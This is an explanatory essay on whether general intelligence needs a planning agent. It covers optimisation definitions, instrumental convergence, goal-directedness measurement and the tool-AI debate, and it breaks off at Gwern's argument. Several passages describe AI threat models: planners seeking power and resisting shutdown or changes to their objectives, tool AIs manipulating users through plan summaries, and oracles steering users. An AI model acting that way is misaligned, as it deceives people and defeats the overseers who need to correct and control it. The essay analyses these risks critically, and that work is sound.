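# Does general intelligence require a planning agent? The argument from optimisation and the evidence for and against it

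## The claim, its parts and its terms

Some of the best-known arguments for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence depend on the claim that any AI capable enough, over a wide enough range of tasks, must contain a process that plans towards objectives. Defenders of this claim reason that intelligence is fundamentally optimisation, and that a system able to optimise in many different settings has to plan. Critics reply that the word "optimisation" is too vague to support that conclusion, and that a system trained to predict is still far from being one that plans.

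Farming gives a simple example of the difference. In the summer of 2025 a University of Chicago group, working with India's agriculture ministry, texted AI forecasts of the monsoon to 38 million farmers. The group had tested seven models against nearly 60 monsoon seasons, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, and the forecasts gave about a month's warning. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* describes how the farmers themselves decided when to plant, whether to buy more seed and whether to switch crops.

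A fan controller for a grain bin, by comparison, can follow a single rule. IHARF's *New insights into natural air grain drying* (2024), a report from a farm research foundation in Saskatchewan, describes one that measures the absolute humidity of the air entering and leaving the bin. It runs the fan only when the air leaving is wetter, because only then is the grain drying. The controller acts without human approval and keeps a harvest dry, but it has no forecast and doesn't compare running the fan tonight with waiting until tomorrow.

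A planning agent would read the forecast, work out what would happen to the grain if it ran the fans tonight, waited until Thursday or sold the crop early, and then choose the option with the best predicted outcome. The forecaster only makes predictions, and the controller acts without planning. The dispute is over whether a forecaster that became good at enough other things would have to become a planning agent or contain one.

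### Prediction, planning and search

*Prediction* is estimating what is or will be the case, without choosing anything to bring it about. *Planning* is choosing an action by forming possible courses of action, predicting their consequences and comparing them. Planning therefore uses prediction, which is one reason the two are easy to confuse. A *planning agent* uses a world model to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. An *objective* is a state of affairs that a system steers towards; it may come with each task or carry over from task to task. A *world model* is information in a system that the system can use to predict how its surroundings change, including in response to actions.

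A planning agent needs two things that a pure forecaster doesn't: a choice of actions and a score for what happens. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives an agent's world model a transition rule T(z′ | z, a), the probability that the world moves from state z to state z′ if the agent takes action a. On the classical account, the agent then picks the policy (a rule for choosing actions from what it has seen) with the highest expected value of u(τ), where τ is a whole course of events and u is its score. Real systems can only approximate this, because the number of possible courses of events is enormous.

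*Search* means generating candidate solutions or action sequences and keeping those that score best. Search alone is not enough to identify a planner. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, describes prediction as a search through hypotheses and planning as a search through policies. On that description, predictors and planners both search, but a predictor's candidates are beliefs and a planner's are actions.

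The difference between training a network and running it matters just as much. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. During training, an algorithm repeatedly changes those numbers to lower some measure of error. A base language model, which developers can train further to make a chatbot, takes in text and gives a probability for each word or word-fragment that might come next. Its training lowers the average surprise, −log s(x), where s(x) is the probability the model gives to a real text x. The numbers normally don't change when someone runs the finished model.

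Training is an optimisation process because it searches a vast space of possible networks for ones with low error. That doesn't mean the network it finds is one too. Training might produce a planner, or it might produce a huge stock of learned rules, more like the fan controller's, that scores equally well.

### Three things "contains a planning agent" can mean

On the weakest reading, an agent is a system that acts as if it pursues goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency this way, as observable behaviour that keeps steering outcomes towards a target despite obstacles. Its example is a chess program that heads for checkmate whatever the opponent does, which counts as agency whether or not the program "wants" to win. This definition is useful for predicting what a system will do, but it covers many systems. On a generous interpretation, it includes the fan controller, since that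 dries the grain through all sorts of weather.

A stronger reading requires a particular mechanism, in which the system searches internally over possible actions as it runs and picks one by its predicted results. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) gives a clear example in MuZero, a program that learns a model of a board game or video game and uses it to plan its moves. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, easily passes the behavioural test because it carries out complex strategies over long stretches of play, but Carlsmith thought it an open question whether it represents the long-term consequences of its actions.

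The strongest reading also requires the system to have objectives of its own that it carries from one task to the next. MuZero has none, since it has nothing to aim at once a game ends. An AI that kept trying to raise a company's earnings after its user had closed the window would have such an objective.

The word "agent" doesn't settle which reading someone has in mind. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) reserves it for systems that have a lasting effect on their environment, keep some memory, and pursue goals through multi-step planning, "not just optimization". A basic chatbot doesn't meet this definition. Genewein and colleagues count a language model that answers questions while interacting with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are pieces of text. The disagreement is about the definition of "agent", not about what the chatbot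 does.

### Why arguments about risk need a planner

Carlsmith's report sets out a six-premise argument that ends with AI systems permanently disempowering humanity. He first put the chance of this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. The argument is about systems that do what he calls agentic planning, which means they form plans and carry them out "in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world".

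Carlsmith makes this part of the opening premise because the rest of the argument depends on it. He is worried about systems that would work against the people trying to contain the damage, which the contamination from a nuclear meltdown doesn't do. To work against people in this way, a system has to recognise that more power would help with its objective, and act accordingly. A system that can't do this may still cause a great deal of harm, but people can contain the harm more easily because the system won't try to gain or keep power. He says "planning" rather than "trying" partly because people readily say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but are much less tempted to say it has a plan.

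The definition is fairly undemanding in other ways. It doesn't require an explicit mathematical objective, lasting objectives, or planning in every circumstance. The system only has to come close enough to planning that people can predict it correctly by treating it as a planner. But a system that writes a business plan on request doesn't count unless it uses plans to choose its own actions.

Carlsmith argues that people will have strong incentives to build planners, mostly because planners are so useful, but also because planning may be the most efficient route to other abilities or may emerge from training without developers intending it. He does not make the stronger claim that intelligence must involve planning. If that claim is true, developers can't build general intelligence and leave planning out. They could not, for instance, get it from tool AI, which reports answers or recommendations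 and leaves the acting to people.

The standard explanation for why a planner with an ordinary objective would seek power is instrumental convergence, an argument made by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. If an AI's objective is to cure a disease, more money and computers would help, and switching the AI off would stop the work. The same is true if the objective is to prove theorems or to win a market. Most objectives therefore give a capable planner some reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even though nobody asked for either. The planner would also resist changes to its objective, since a system with a different objective would stop pursuing the present one. Carlsmith points to a small-scale example in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek. The reward depended only on seeing and being seen, but the teams learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in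 place. It is unclear how much planning the players did.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this conflates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first is easy to accept, but the others don't follow from it. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole.

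The objection looks logically correct, so the claim holds only as a tendency to seek power. The strength of that tendency depends on what else the system values and how easily it can get the power. As Carlsmith points out, most people won't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

### Agency comes in degrees

The AI researcher Richard Ngo splits goal-directed agency into six components, and a system can have more or less of each. The distinction used so far, between systems that are planning agents and systems that are not, is therefore too simple.

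| Component | What it involves | What falling short might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model with a detailed picture of the world that leaves the model itself out |
| Planning | Considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones | A system that considers only a few permitted kinds of plan |
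| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps to a rule whatever comes of it |
| Scale | Responding to effects that are far away or far in the future | An agent that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Pulling as a whole towards the one plan it judges best | A person whose impulses and considered aims conflict |
| Flexibility | Changing the plan as circumstances change | A system that makes one plan at the start and never revisits it |

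The monsoon forecaster would score close to zero on most rows, and people score well below the maximum on several. Ngo thinks these abilities develop only where training selects for them, so a system could answer questions no human can answer and still have very little agency. He also sees a case for expecting agency, since training in a rich, open-ended environment rewards systems that strategise over long periods, and commercial pressure favours such training because its products are more useful.

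### Five steps

The five steps below break down what the argument must establish to get from "intelligence is optimisation" to a reason to worry about systems that people might actually build. No single author lays it out in these five steps.

1. Definition. "Optimisation" has to name a real property of systems, and not just an observer's way of describing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the argument's best-known defender, uses the word for reliably reaching outcomes that rank high by some ordering and would rarely come about by chance. If almost anything fits that description, then calling an AI an optimiser says nothing about what it will do next.

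2. Generality. Competence across many domains has to require a lot of optimisation. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need planning, as Carlsmith notes, while running a business or a series of experiments seems to. He also warns that people have a poor record of inferring that a machine will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. Someone who watched squirrels bury nuts for the winter might wrongly credit them with a plan.

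3. Location. The optimisation has to happen inside the finished system as it runs. With the monsoon forecasts, the planning was in the farmers. With a network of learned rules, the search was in the training. It isn't always obvious where "the system" ends, though. Carlsmith imagines a company that splits its strategy between several models: one proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical. No single model is a planner, but the combination is.

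4. Objectives. The process has to aim at lasting objectives about the world, such as a company's growth over five years, and not just at finishing the job in hand. In a 2025 essay Carlsmith gives the case of an AI with ten minutes to complete a coding task. Extra computing power might help in principle, but there may be no time to hack into any. The training set-up doesn't reveal the objective either, because, as Levine points out, a system trained to maximise a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal.

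5. Timing. Systems built in the near term have to plan internally and aim that planning at lasting objectives. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions for seeking power, though he also expects that people could get a great deal of useful work from AIs that don't. On one set of software tasks, the length of job that AI systems complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs, had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026, Levine reports. It had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. That is a fact about behaviour, and it leaves open what goes on inside.

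A critic who refutes the generality step has refuted the claim that general intelligence requires a planning agent, but such agents may still appear. Genewein and colleagues hold that a system could in theory be highly capable without being an agent. For example, an "oracle" might answer questions at a superhuman level while pursuing no goals. They still expect the most influential systems to be autonomous, because human oversight is slow and expensive. They are also a little worried about the oracle, because if its only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors, it would benefit from making the world more predictable and from nudging its users towards questions with predictable answers.

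In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) writes that whether general intelligence must generate its own goals is "among the most contested questions in the field". Bakshi is a lawyer surveying several disciplines, so the remark carries less weight than the DeepMind report, but the literature is divided on the question. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that intelligence requires motivation, because intelligence is largely the ability to accomplish goals and something has to set the goals and measure progress towards them. But it allows that people could formulate a sufficiently complex goal and give it to a digital agent. So even on this view, an intelligent system needs a goal but doesn't have to generate it.

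## Whether evolution, a thermostat and a rolling stone are all optimisers

Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at his idea of an optimisation process while writing a science-fiction story. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he recalls that until then he had seen natural selection and human intelligence as opposites. Selection is blind and has to try everything out in reality, whereas people can look ahead by simulating events in their heads. The story added a third case, a physical effect similar to a device he calls an Outcome Pump, which makes an outcome happen without thinking or evolving. If C has to happen, then so does B, which leads to C, and so does A, which leads to B. Yudkowsky asked what the three cases had in common, and answered that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

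He avoided the word "goal" because people who hear it imagine an agent that wants something, and then wonder whether the agent might reconsider, or notice that its programmers meant to ask for something else. Those questions make no sense for an Outcome Pump. *Optimization* (2008), an essay from the same year, makes the point more bluntly, saying that if an AI's actions wipe out humanity, everyone is still dead, even if someone insists that the AI is mechanical and "not really intelligent". So the claim that a capable AI is an optimisation process is supposed to need no theory of minds, though it does need a way to tell how narrow a region the process hits.

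### The measure

Yudkowsky sets out the calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008):

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the preferences of the process.
2. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process achieved.
3. Divide by the total number of possible outcomes.
4. Take minus the logarithm to base 2, which gives a score in bits.

As a formula:

bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

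Suppose a process achieves the best of a million possible outcomes. The fraction of outcomes at least that good is 1/1,000,000, so the score is 19.9 bits. The score rises by one bit each time that fraction halves. The tenth-best outcome would score 16.6 bits, the median one 1 bit and the worst one 0.

A high score doesn't require a perfect result. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would make a car, so the Corolla's designers score highly even though a few arrangements would make a faster or safer car.

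The score ignores the resources a process uses, so it isn't yet a measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky suggests dividing it by those resources, which makes intelligence efficient optimisation. He calls this "efficient cross-domain optimization", because a system that is good at only one thing shouldn't qualify. Evolution is stupid by this standard, since human engineers need far less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, uses "optimization power" for a similar definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

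### Who supplies the ranking?

Suppose a stone rolls down a hillside and stops in one of 1,024 squares of equal size. It scores 10 bits under a ranking that puts that square first, because it has hit a target of one in 1,024, and 0 bits under the reverse ranking. The stone's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the score depends on the ranking someone chooses, and they can always choose one afterwards that gives a high score.

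Yudkowsky saw this problem. Suppose thirty coin flips produce a random-looking string. He asks how you know that no mind wanted exactly that string. He answers that it only makes sense to credit a process with preferences if doing so shortens the total message you need to describe what happens. For a single roll of the stone, naming a preferred square takes 10 bits and saves 10 bits, so the message gets no shorter. If someone releases the stone fifty times and it stops in the same square every time, naming the square still takes 10 bits but saves 500, so the stone meets this condition. Yudkowsky adds a second condition, that no better description does without talk of optimisation. The stone fails it, because "there is a hollow in that square" is a better description.

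This is a good answer to made-up rankings, but it weakens the definition step, which needs optimisation to be a real property of the system. *Measuring Optimization Power* concedes that the second condition concerns what the observer knows, since a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts without needing to mention what the person wanted. The observer's knowledge affects whether "optimiser" is the most useful name for the pattern, but not the pattern itself. An ordinary player who bet on beating the chess computer Deep Blue would almost certainly have lost, however they described the machine.

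The score also depends on how you count outcomes. If you divide each square on the hillside into a hundred smaller ones, the same stone, again landing in the top-ranked square, scores 16.6 bits instead of 10. Counting by likelihood instead of area requires a baseline that describes the world without the optimiser, so you need to know what the optimiser is before you can measure it. If half of all stones end up in the hollow anyway, landing there is worth only 1 bit. But a chess player's brain also obeys physics, and a baseline that included enough physics would make the winning moves just as unsurprising. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a forum post on the same problem, asks what a million "random tries" are supposed to be.

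A low score can be evidence that no optimiser was at work. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if any optimiser would have scored at least 100 bits, then a score of 10 bits counts against the presence of one, even though chance would produce a score that high only once in 1,024 tries.

The score doesn't measure effort either. A program that tries every option gets the maximum score if it has time to finish. A defender in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power* replies that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline, so a slow search that runs out of time scores nothing. That answers the example of the slow program, but not a better one from another commenter. Finding the number that you must add to 5 to get 12 is trivial, while finding values that make a long logical formula true can be extremely hard. If the sizes of the problems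 are chosen suitably, a random guess has the same chance of solving either, so a pocket calculator that solves the first gets the same number of bits as an excellent logic solver that solves the second. Dividing the score by the resources used helps only if someone can say how much the easy and hard problems should need.

### Optimisation without foresight

Evolution is a much stronger candidate than the stone. Shaking a box of atoms will practically never produce a rabbit, but natural selection keeps the mutations that help, and after a few billion years it produces one. Nothing in the process forms a course of action or predicts where it would lead, because selection works only on organisms that already exist. So a process can be a powerful optimiser without planning, and even if intelligence is optimisation, it doesn't follow that an intelligent system has to plan.

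Yudkowsky agrees about evolution, but he objects to lumping it together with design by intelligent beings. He also notes that a population can cycle: gene variant A drives out B, B drives out C, and C drives out A. No consistent ranking puts each winner above the loser, so it is wrong to call this cycle optimisation.

Someone defending the argument could say that evolution was slow because it had to try everything out for real, so a system that does comparable work in an afternoon must be testing its ideas in a faster way, most obviously in a model of the world, which means it plans. This is plausible, and a much better argument for planning than the bare definition of optimisation, but it rests on a new premise, that only foresight can make optimisation efficient. A system can also be quick because an earlier process did the slow part. A squirrel can quickly decide to bury a nut because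 evolution developed the behaviour over many generations.

### Bottle caps, livers and thermostats

Several people have tried to repair the definition so that it excludes silly cases. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, supplied two of the best-known ones. He was criticising a family of definitions, which he summarises in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Under these definitions, a system optimises for something if there is more of it than there would be without the system, or with a randomly scrambled version in its place. A bottle cap passes this test because water stays in the bottle with the cap on and escapes without it, yet the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed.

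Yudkowsky's description test rules out the cap as an optimiser, because "rigid lid" is short and predicts everything the cap does. Filan's other case is a liver, which seems to optimise its owner's bank balance because the owner couldn't earn any money without it. A liver is too complicated for a two-word description, but the bank balance wouldn't help anyone predict how the liver handles a toxin. The test therefore still seems to work, perhaps by classing the liver as an optimiser of blood chemistry.

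Filan later noticed that the test of removing the system also misses real optimisers. The idea comes from Frankfurt cases, which philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for an act they couldn't have avoided. Suppose a heating controller keeps a room at 20°, and a backup would take over at once if it broke. The room would be just as warm without the first controller, so the test implies that it does nothing.

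In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines optimisation as a property of a whole physical system, so there is no need to identify a part that does the optimising. A system qualifies if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that guesses the square root of two, works out which way the error slopes, takes a small step down the slope and repeats. If you overwrite the guess with another number while the program is running, it still reaches the square root of two. A team of builders also qualifies if they put back a wall that someone took down overnight. Billiard balls don't qualify, because a nudge to one changes where they come to rest, and neither does a satellite, because it stays in whatever new orbit you push it into.

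On this definition the bottle cap is not an optimiser, because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint thinks the question about the liver is a mistake, like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. But the rolling stone does count as an optimiser, because it reaches the bottom of the valley from anywhere on the slopes, even if something changes its position or speed on the way. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier across the slope would stop the stone, whereas a robot with the goal of getting it to the bottom could lift it over.

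Flint also asks whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target. Altering a few of the robot's memory cells might make it carry the ball to the top of the hill, but no such change would redirect a ball rolling on its own. This matters for the argument about risk, because a system with a stored target can end up with one that nobody intended. However, this test doesn't single out planners, since a thermostat also has a stored target, which anyone can change by turning the dial. The definition also leaves out some capable AI. Flint himself gives the example of a network that recognises faces in a single pass and has no tendency to move towards anything.

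Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) proposes to repair the concept of optimisation by dividing it in two. *Selection* means trying many candidates, getting feedback on each and keeping the best. *Control* means acting in the world with only one attempt, as a heat-seeking missile does. Yudkowsky's measure works reasonably well for selection, where anyone can inspect the candidates and the scoring rule. It is much more subjective for control, because the missile takes only one path and the observer has to decide which other paths were possible and what a missile that wasn't optimising would have done.

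Demski classes thermostats, plants and missiles as controllers. A missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but it probably steers by formula without comparing alternatives. A chess program is a controller that uses selection to choose each move. Demski thinks using selection in this way is the best known method for building a very powerful controller, though systems start to look like agents somewhere before they become that powerful. He was replying to a narrower definition, on which a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well by an objective it represents explicitly. That definition excludes bottle caps, but it also excludes plants, and Demski thinks some dangerous controllers might be more like plants. They could go badly wrong, though not by planning to betray anyone.

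The table applies these ideas to the same six cases. Where the writers don't discuss a case, the entry is an inference from their definitions.

| System | Is a goal part of the best short description? | Does it reach a small target despite disturbance? | Selection or control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No, the slope explains it | Yes, within the valley | Neither |
| Bottle cap | No, it is a rigid lid | No | Neither |
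| Thermostat | No, one rule covers it | Yes | Control |
| Tree | Perhaps | Yes | Control |
| Natural selection | Often | Unclear, as it has no obvious end point | Selection |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, it can win from many positions | Control, with selection inside |

The chess program is the only one of the six that plans. Only the last of the three tests separates it from the other five, and it does so based on how the program works inside.

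Later formal definitions mostly start from a known objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a Boltzmann optimiser, which in its standard form gives each state x a probability proportional to p(x) × e^(λf(x)), where p(x) is the starting probability, f(x) is the value of the state and λ is the optimising power. When λ is 0, nothing changes. In the paper's example with four states, by the time λ reaches 10 only the best state is still gaining probability. This is useful for studying what happens as an optimiser gets stronger, and it is smoother than counting outcomes. But someone has to supply f, so the ranking objection applies here as it did to the stone.

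### How general can an optimiser be?

The no-free-lunch theorems pose a problem for the "cross-domain" part of Yudkowsky's definition. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best known of them in 1997. It states that all search methods that never try the same option twice have the same average performance over every possible problem of a given size, if each problem counts equally.

You can see why with three boxes, each either empty or containing a coin. There are eight possible arrangements. Suppose you open the first box and find a coin. Four arrangements remain. The second box has a coin in two of them, and the third box also has a coin in two, so what you found in the first box doesn't help you choose which to open next. Whatever method you use, you will find at least one coin within two tries in six of the eight arrangements.

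The no-free-lunch theorems show that no optimiser beats blind guessing across all logically possible problems. But real problems have patterns. The ground a metre away is usually at about the same height as the ground under your feet, so a method that assumes this will do well on real hills. *Measuring Optimization Power* mentions the theorems in passing, as showing that thinking would be impossible in a universe of maximum disorder. "General" therefore has to mean good at a wide range of the problems in our fairly orderly world.

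That's enough to show that the theorems don't rule out general intelligence, but they don't support the case for planning either. A planner does no better than a rule-follower when you average over all possible problems. If planning has an advantage, it comes from facts about the world and the tasks, and anyone arguing for planning needs to say which facts.

### Can anyone measure a goal?

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed the closest formal counterpart to Yudkowsky's description test. They define a system as goal-directed towards something to the extent that you can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising for that thing. A mouse in a maze gets the highest possible score if it always takes the best route to the cheese and the lowest if it wanders at random.

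*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective. In one of its technical counterexamples, the cheese is removed, so every route is equally good and a wandering mouse can't be distinguished from an optimal one. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse, with the same result. MacDermott's group can reply that a system never counts as directed towards something it can't affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard admit that this may answer the stone example.

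Their objection about the level of detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not go for cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. All these goals may lead to the same moves in the maze. Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either, since different systems can pursue the same goal through different machinery. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence, because the classifier saw only raw weights, and researchers more often look at a network's activity while it is running.

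In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, text maps of small mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model made more mistakes in bigger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

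An observer who saw only those moves might conclude that the model had a second goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, along with plans several steps long, and the model's moves broadly fitted both. Probing can therefore distinguish a system that has lost track of the maze from one that isn't trying to reach the goal. This is the best reply to Rajcic and Søgaard so far, but it is partial. The researchers had set the goal themselves and knew what to look for, and the results don't show whether the model was trying to reach the goal square or to follow its instructions.

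Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise the worry. They argue that to decide whether a thermostat is an agent, you first have to choose where its boundary is, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can have the "goal" of setting it to 20°. They call such a set of choices a reference frame. This is less alarming than it sounds, because speed also depends on a reference frame and police can still enforce speed limits. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, although they haven't worked out how. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as practical tools if people state their assumptions. That may be enough for an argument about risk, because a system that reliably gets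 round the people trying to stop it is a problem for them in any sensible frame.

### Intelligence and power

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects to the other half of the definition. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, who then asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concluded that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived by that definition. Rulers are powerful because large numbers of people accept their authority and cooperate with them, and physicists mostly don't run countries. Patel thinks training AI on valuable tasks such as coding makes it smarter in the way physicists are, which is only loosely connected with power.

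Yudkowsky's definition can be partly defended, because it divides by resources and Stalin had an entire state at his disposal. But nobody knows how to put a government's authority, a billion dollars and an hour of thought on the same scale. A reader of the essay replied that an AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. That could happen, but it is a prediction about what someone might build, which a definition of intelligence can't establish.

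Patel's example shows that "intelligence" has two senses in the argument. If it means achieving goals in the world, then a very intelligent system steers the world effectively almost by definition. But a system that is brilliant at proving theorems or predicting protein structures may not be very intelligent in that sense. Someone who relies on this meaning to show that intelligence needs optimisation can't then use scores in mathematics and coding to show that such intelligence is coming.

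### What would establish the first two steps

For the definition step, researchers would need to fix the boundary of the system, its ranking of outcomes and the baseline before they saw what it did. They would then have to predict its responses to disturbances it hasn't met, and do so better than someone with a short list of rules. The evidence would be stronger if they could also find where the system stores its target, change it and see the behaviour change to match. A thermostat passes this second test but fails the prediction test, since the rule "turn the heating on below 20°" predicts it perfectly well. A system that passed both would be an optimiser in a meaningful sense, though it still might not plan.

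The generality step needs a definite list of tasks that doesn't simply amount to "achieving goals". It also needs a reason to think that doing them all requires a great deal of optimisation and, if the conclusion is to be about planning, something that compares possible actions by their consequences. A theorem might establish this, or a long run of failed attempts to do without planning might make it likely. A system that mastered the whole list through learned rules would refute the claim about planning, provided no such comparison took place in it or in the process that produced it. A network trained on human writing would be a less clear case, because the people who wrote the text did plenty of planning.

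## Google Maps and the idea of general AI as a tool

A program can search through possible actions, pick the best one and leave somebody else to carry it out. In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this point to attack the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an agent.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces Karnofsky's example of a tool, Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who doesn't like it can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky says the program isn't trying to maximise any single quantity, so it has no reason to trick the driver into taking a particular road. He accepts that someone could fit a utility function (a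 numerical score for outcomes) to what the program does, but points out that this is true of any behaviour.

### Report or execute

Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as two procedures:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given the data set D | Calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given the data set D |
| Step 2 | Show the user A, its likely effects along the way and other actions that score well | Carry out A |

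Only step 2 differs. IBM's quiz program Watson, for example, could either speak its answer on *Jeopardy!* or just display its top candidates with a score for each.

Much of the planning argument applies to Google Maps. The program itself plans while it runs, by forming possible courses of action, predicting how long each would take and comparing them. The location step therefore holds, at least for finding routes. But the program doesn't drive the car, and it has an objective only from when a user requests a route until it displays one. If general AI worked in the same way, intelligence might require planning without requiring a planning agent.

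Karnofsky thought such an AI was possible and "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He argued that practically all software could run as a tool, and that software kept overtaking people in surprising new areas. He also suspected, though not very confidently, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing anything. If programmers can find where in the code the scoring ends, they can leave out the instructions to act and let people inspect the options instead.

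Karnofsky answered two objections. The first was that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. The second was that a tool would take dangerous actions to collect data. He replied that it would treat its data, D, as fixed, and that if more data would help, it could recommend collecting some and leave the decision to people.

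The ease of changing step 2 is also a weakness of the proposal. As one commenter pointed out, anyone with a tool AI can fairly easily turn it into an agent.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In an earlier essay, which Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky considered an AI that only answers questions. He wrote that it would still need goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan what to learn and pick good answers out of a vast space of possible ones. Since good answers make up only a small part of that space, he argued, a system that finds them must be a powerful optimisation process.

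Karnofsky found this argument vague. Hitting a small target may also show only that a system is optimising, not that it has to carry out its answer or keep an objective afterwards. A good route across a city is a small target among all possible routes, and Google Maps finds one without acting on it.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, mostly argues instead that a tool would be hard to build and less safe than it sounds. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome and reports the best one. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a route-finder can't check everything, so it uses shortcuts that partly determine its answer. He gave the Rubik's Cube as a harder case. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or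 fewer. A tool that did better than humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, rather than just compare routes.

Reporting a result can also require planning. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A useful explanation has to leave out nearly all of them. To choose what to keep, the program may have to predict what the user will understand from different explanations, in which case it is planning what to tell the user, and the report is itself an action.

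Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools versus agents* that almost the whole problem lies in this summary. A real plan would be a long list of emails, payments and computer commands, so people would have to judge it by the summary. If the designers reward summaries that people later agree were good, a plan that manipulates those people could score very well. Armstrong adds that most plans would go better with the AI's continued help, so the top-scoring plans would tend to bring people back to it, even if it had no preferences of its own.

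Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that he couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations either, but that the map on the screen shows him what he needs. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is nowhere near as complex as a brain. The winning entry in Netflix's film recommendation contest blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its recommendations would be considerably harder to explain than Google Maps' routes. In this respect, neural networks have turned out to be much more like the Netflix entry than Google Maps.

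None of this shows that general AI has to be an agent. Yudkowsky allowed that a planning tool might turn out to be the best design, and he called a superhuman planning tool that didn't improve itself unlikely but not impossible. His main safety point was that tools and agents would be much more alike internally than they looked from the outside, so their designers would face many of the same problems.

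His argument against the "default picture" was more successful. Most software acts without first showing a person a list of options. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places orders within microseconds. People notice the software that displays things to them, so Karnofsky's sample was biased towards tools.

### Why owners would pay for an agent

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the best-known case that tool AIs won't last. Gwern's two arguments need separate treatment because one is about what people will buy and the other about what makes a system intelligent.

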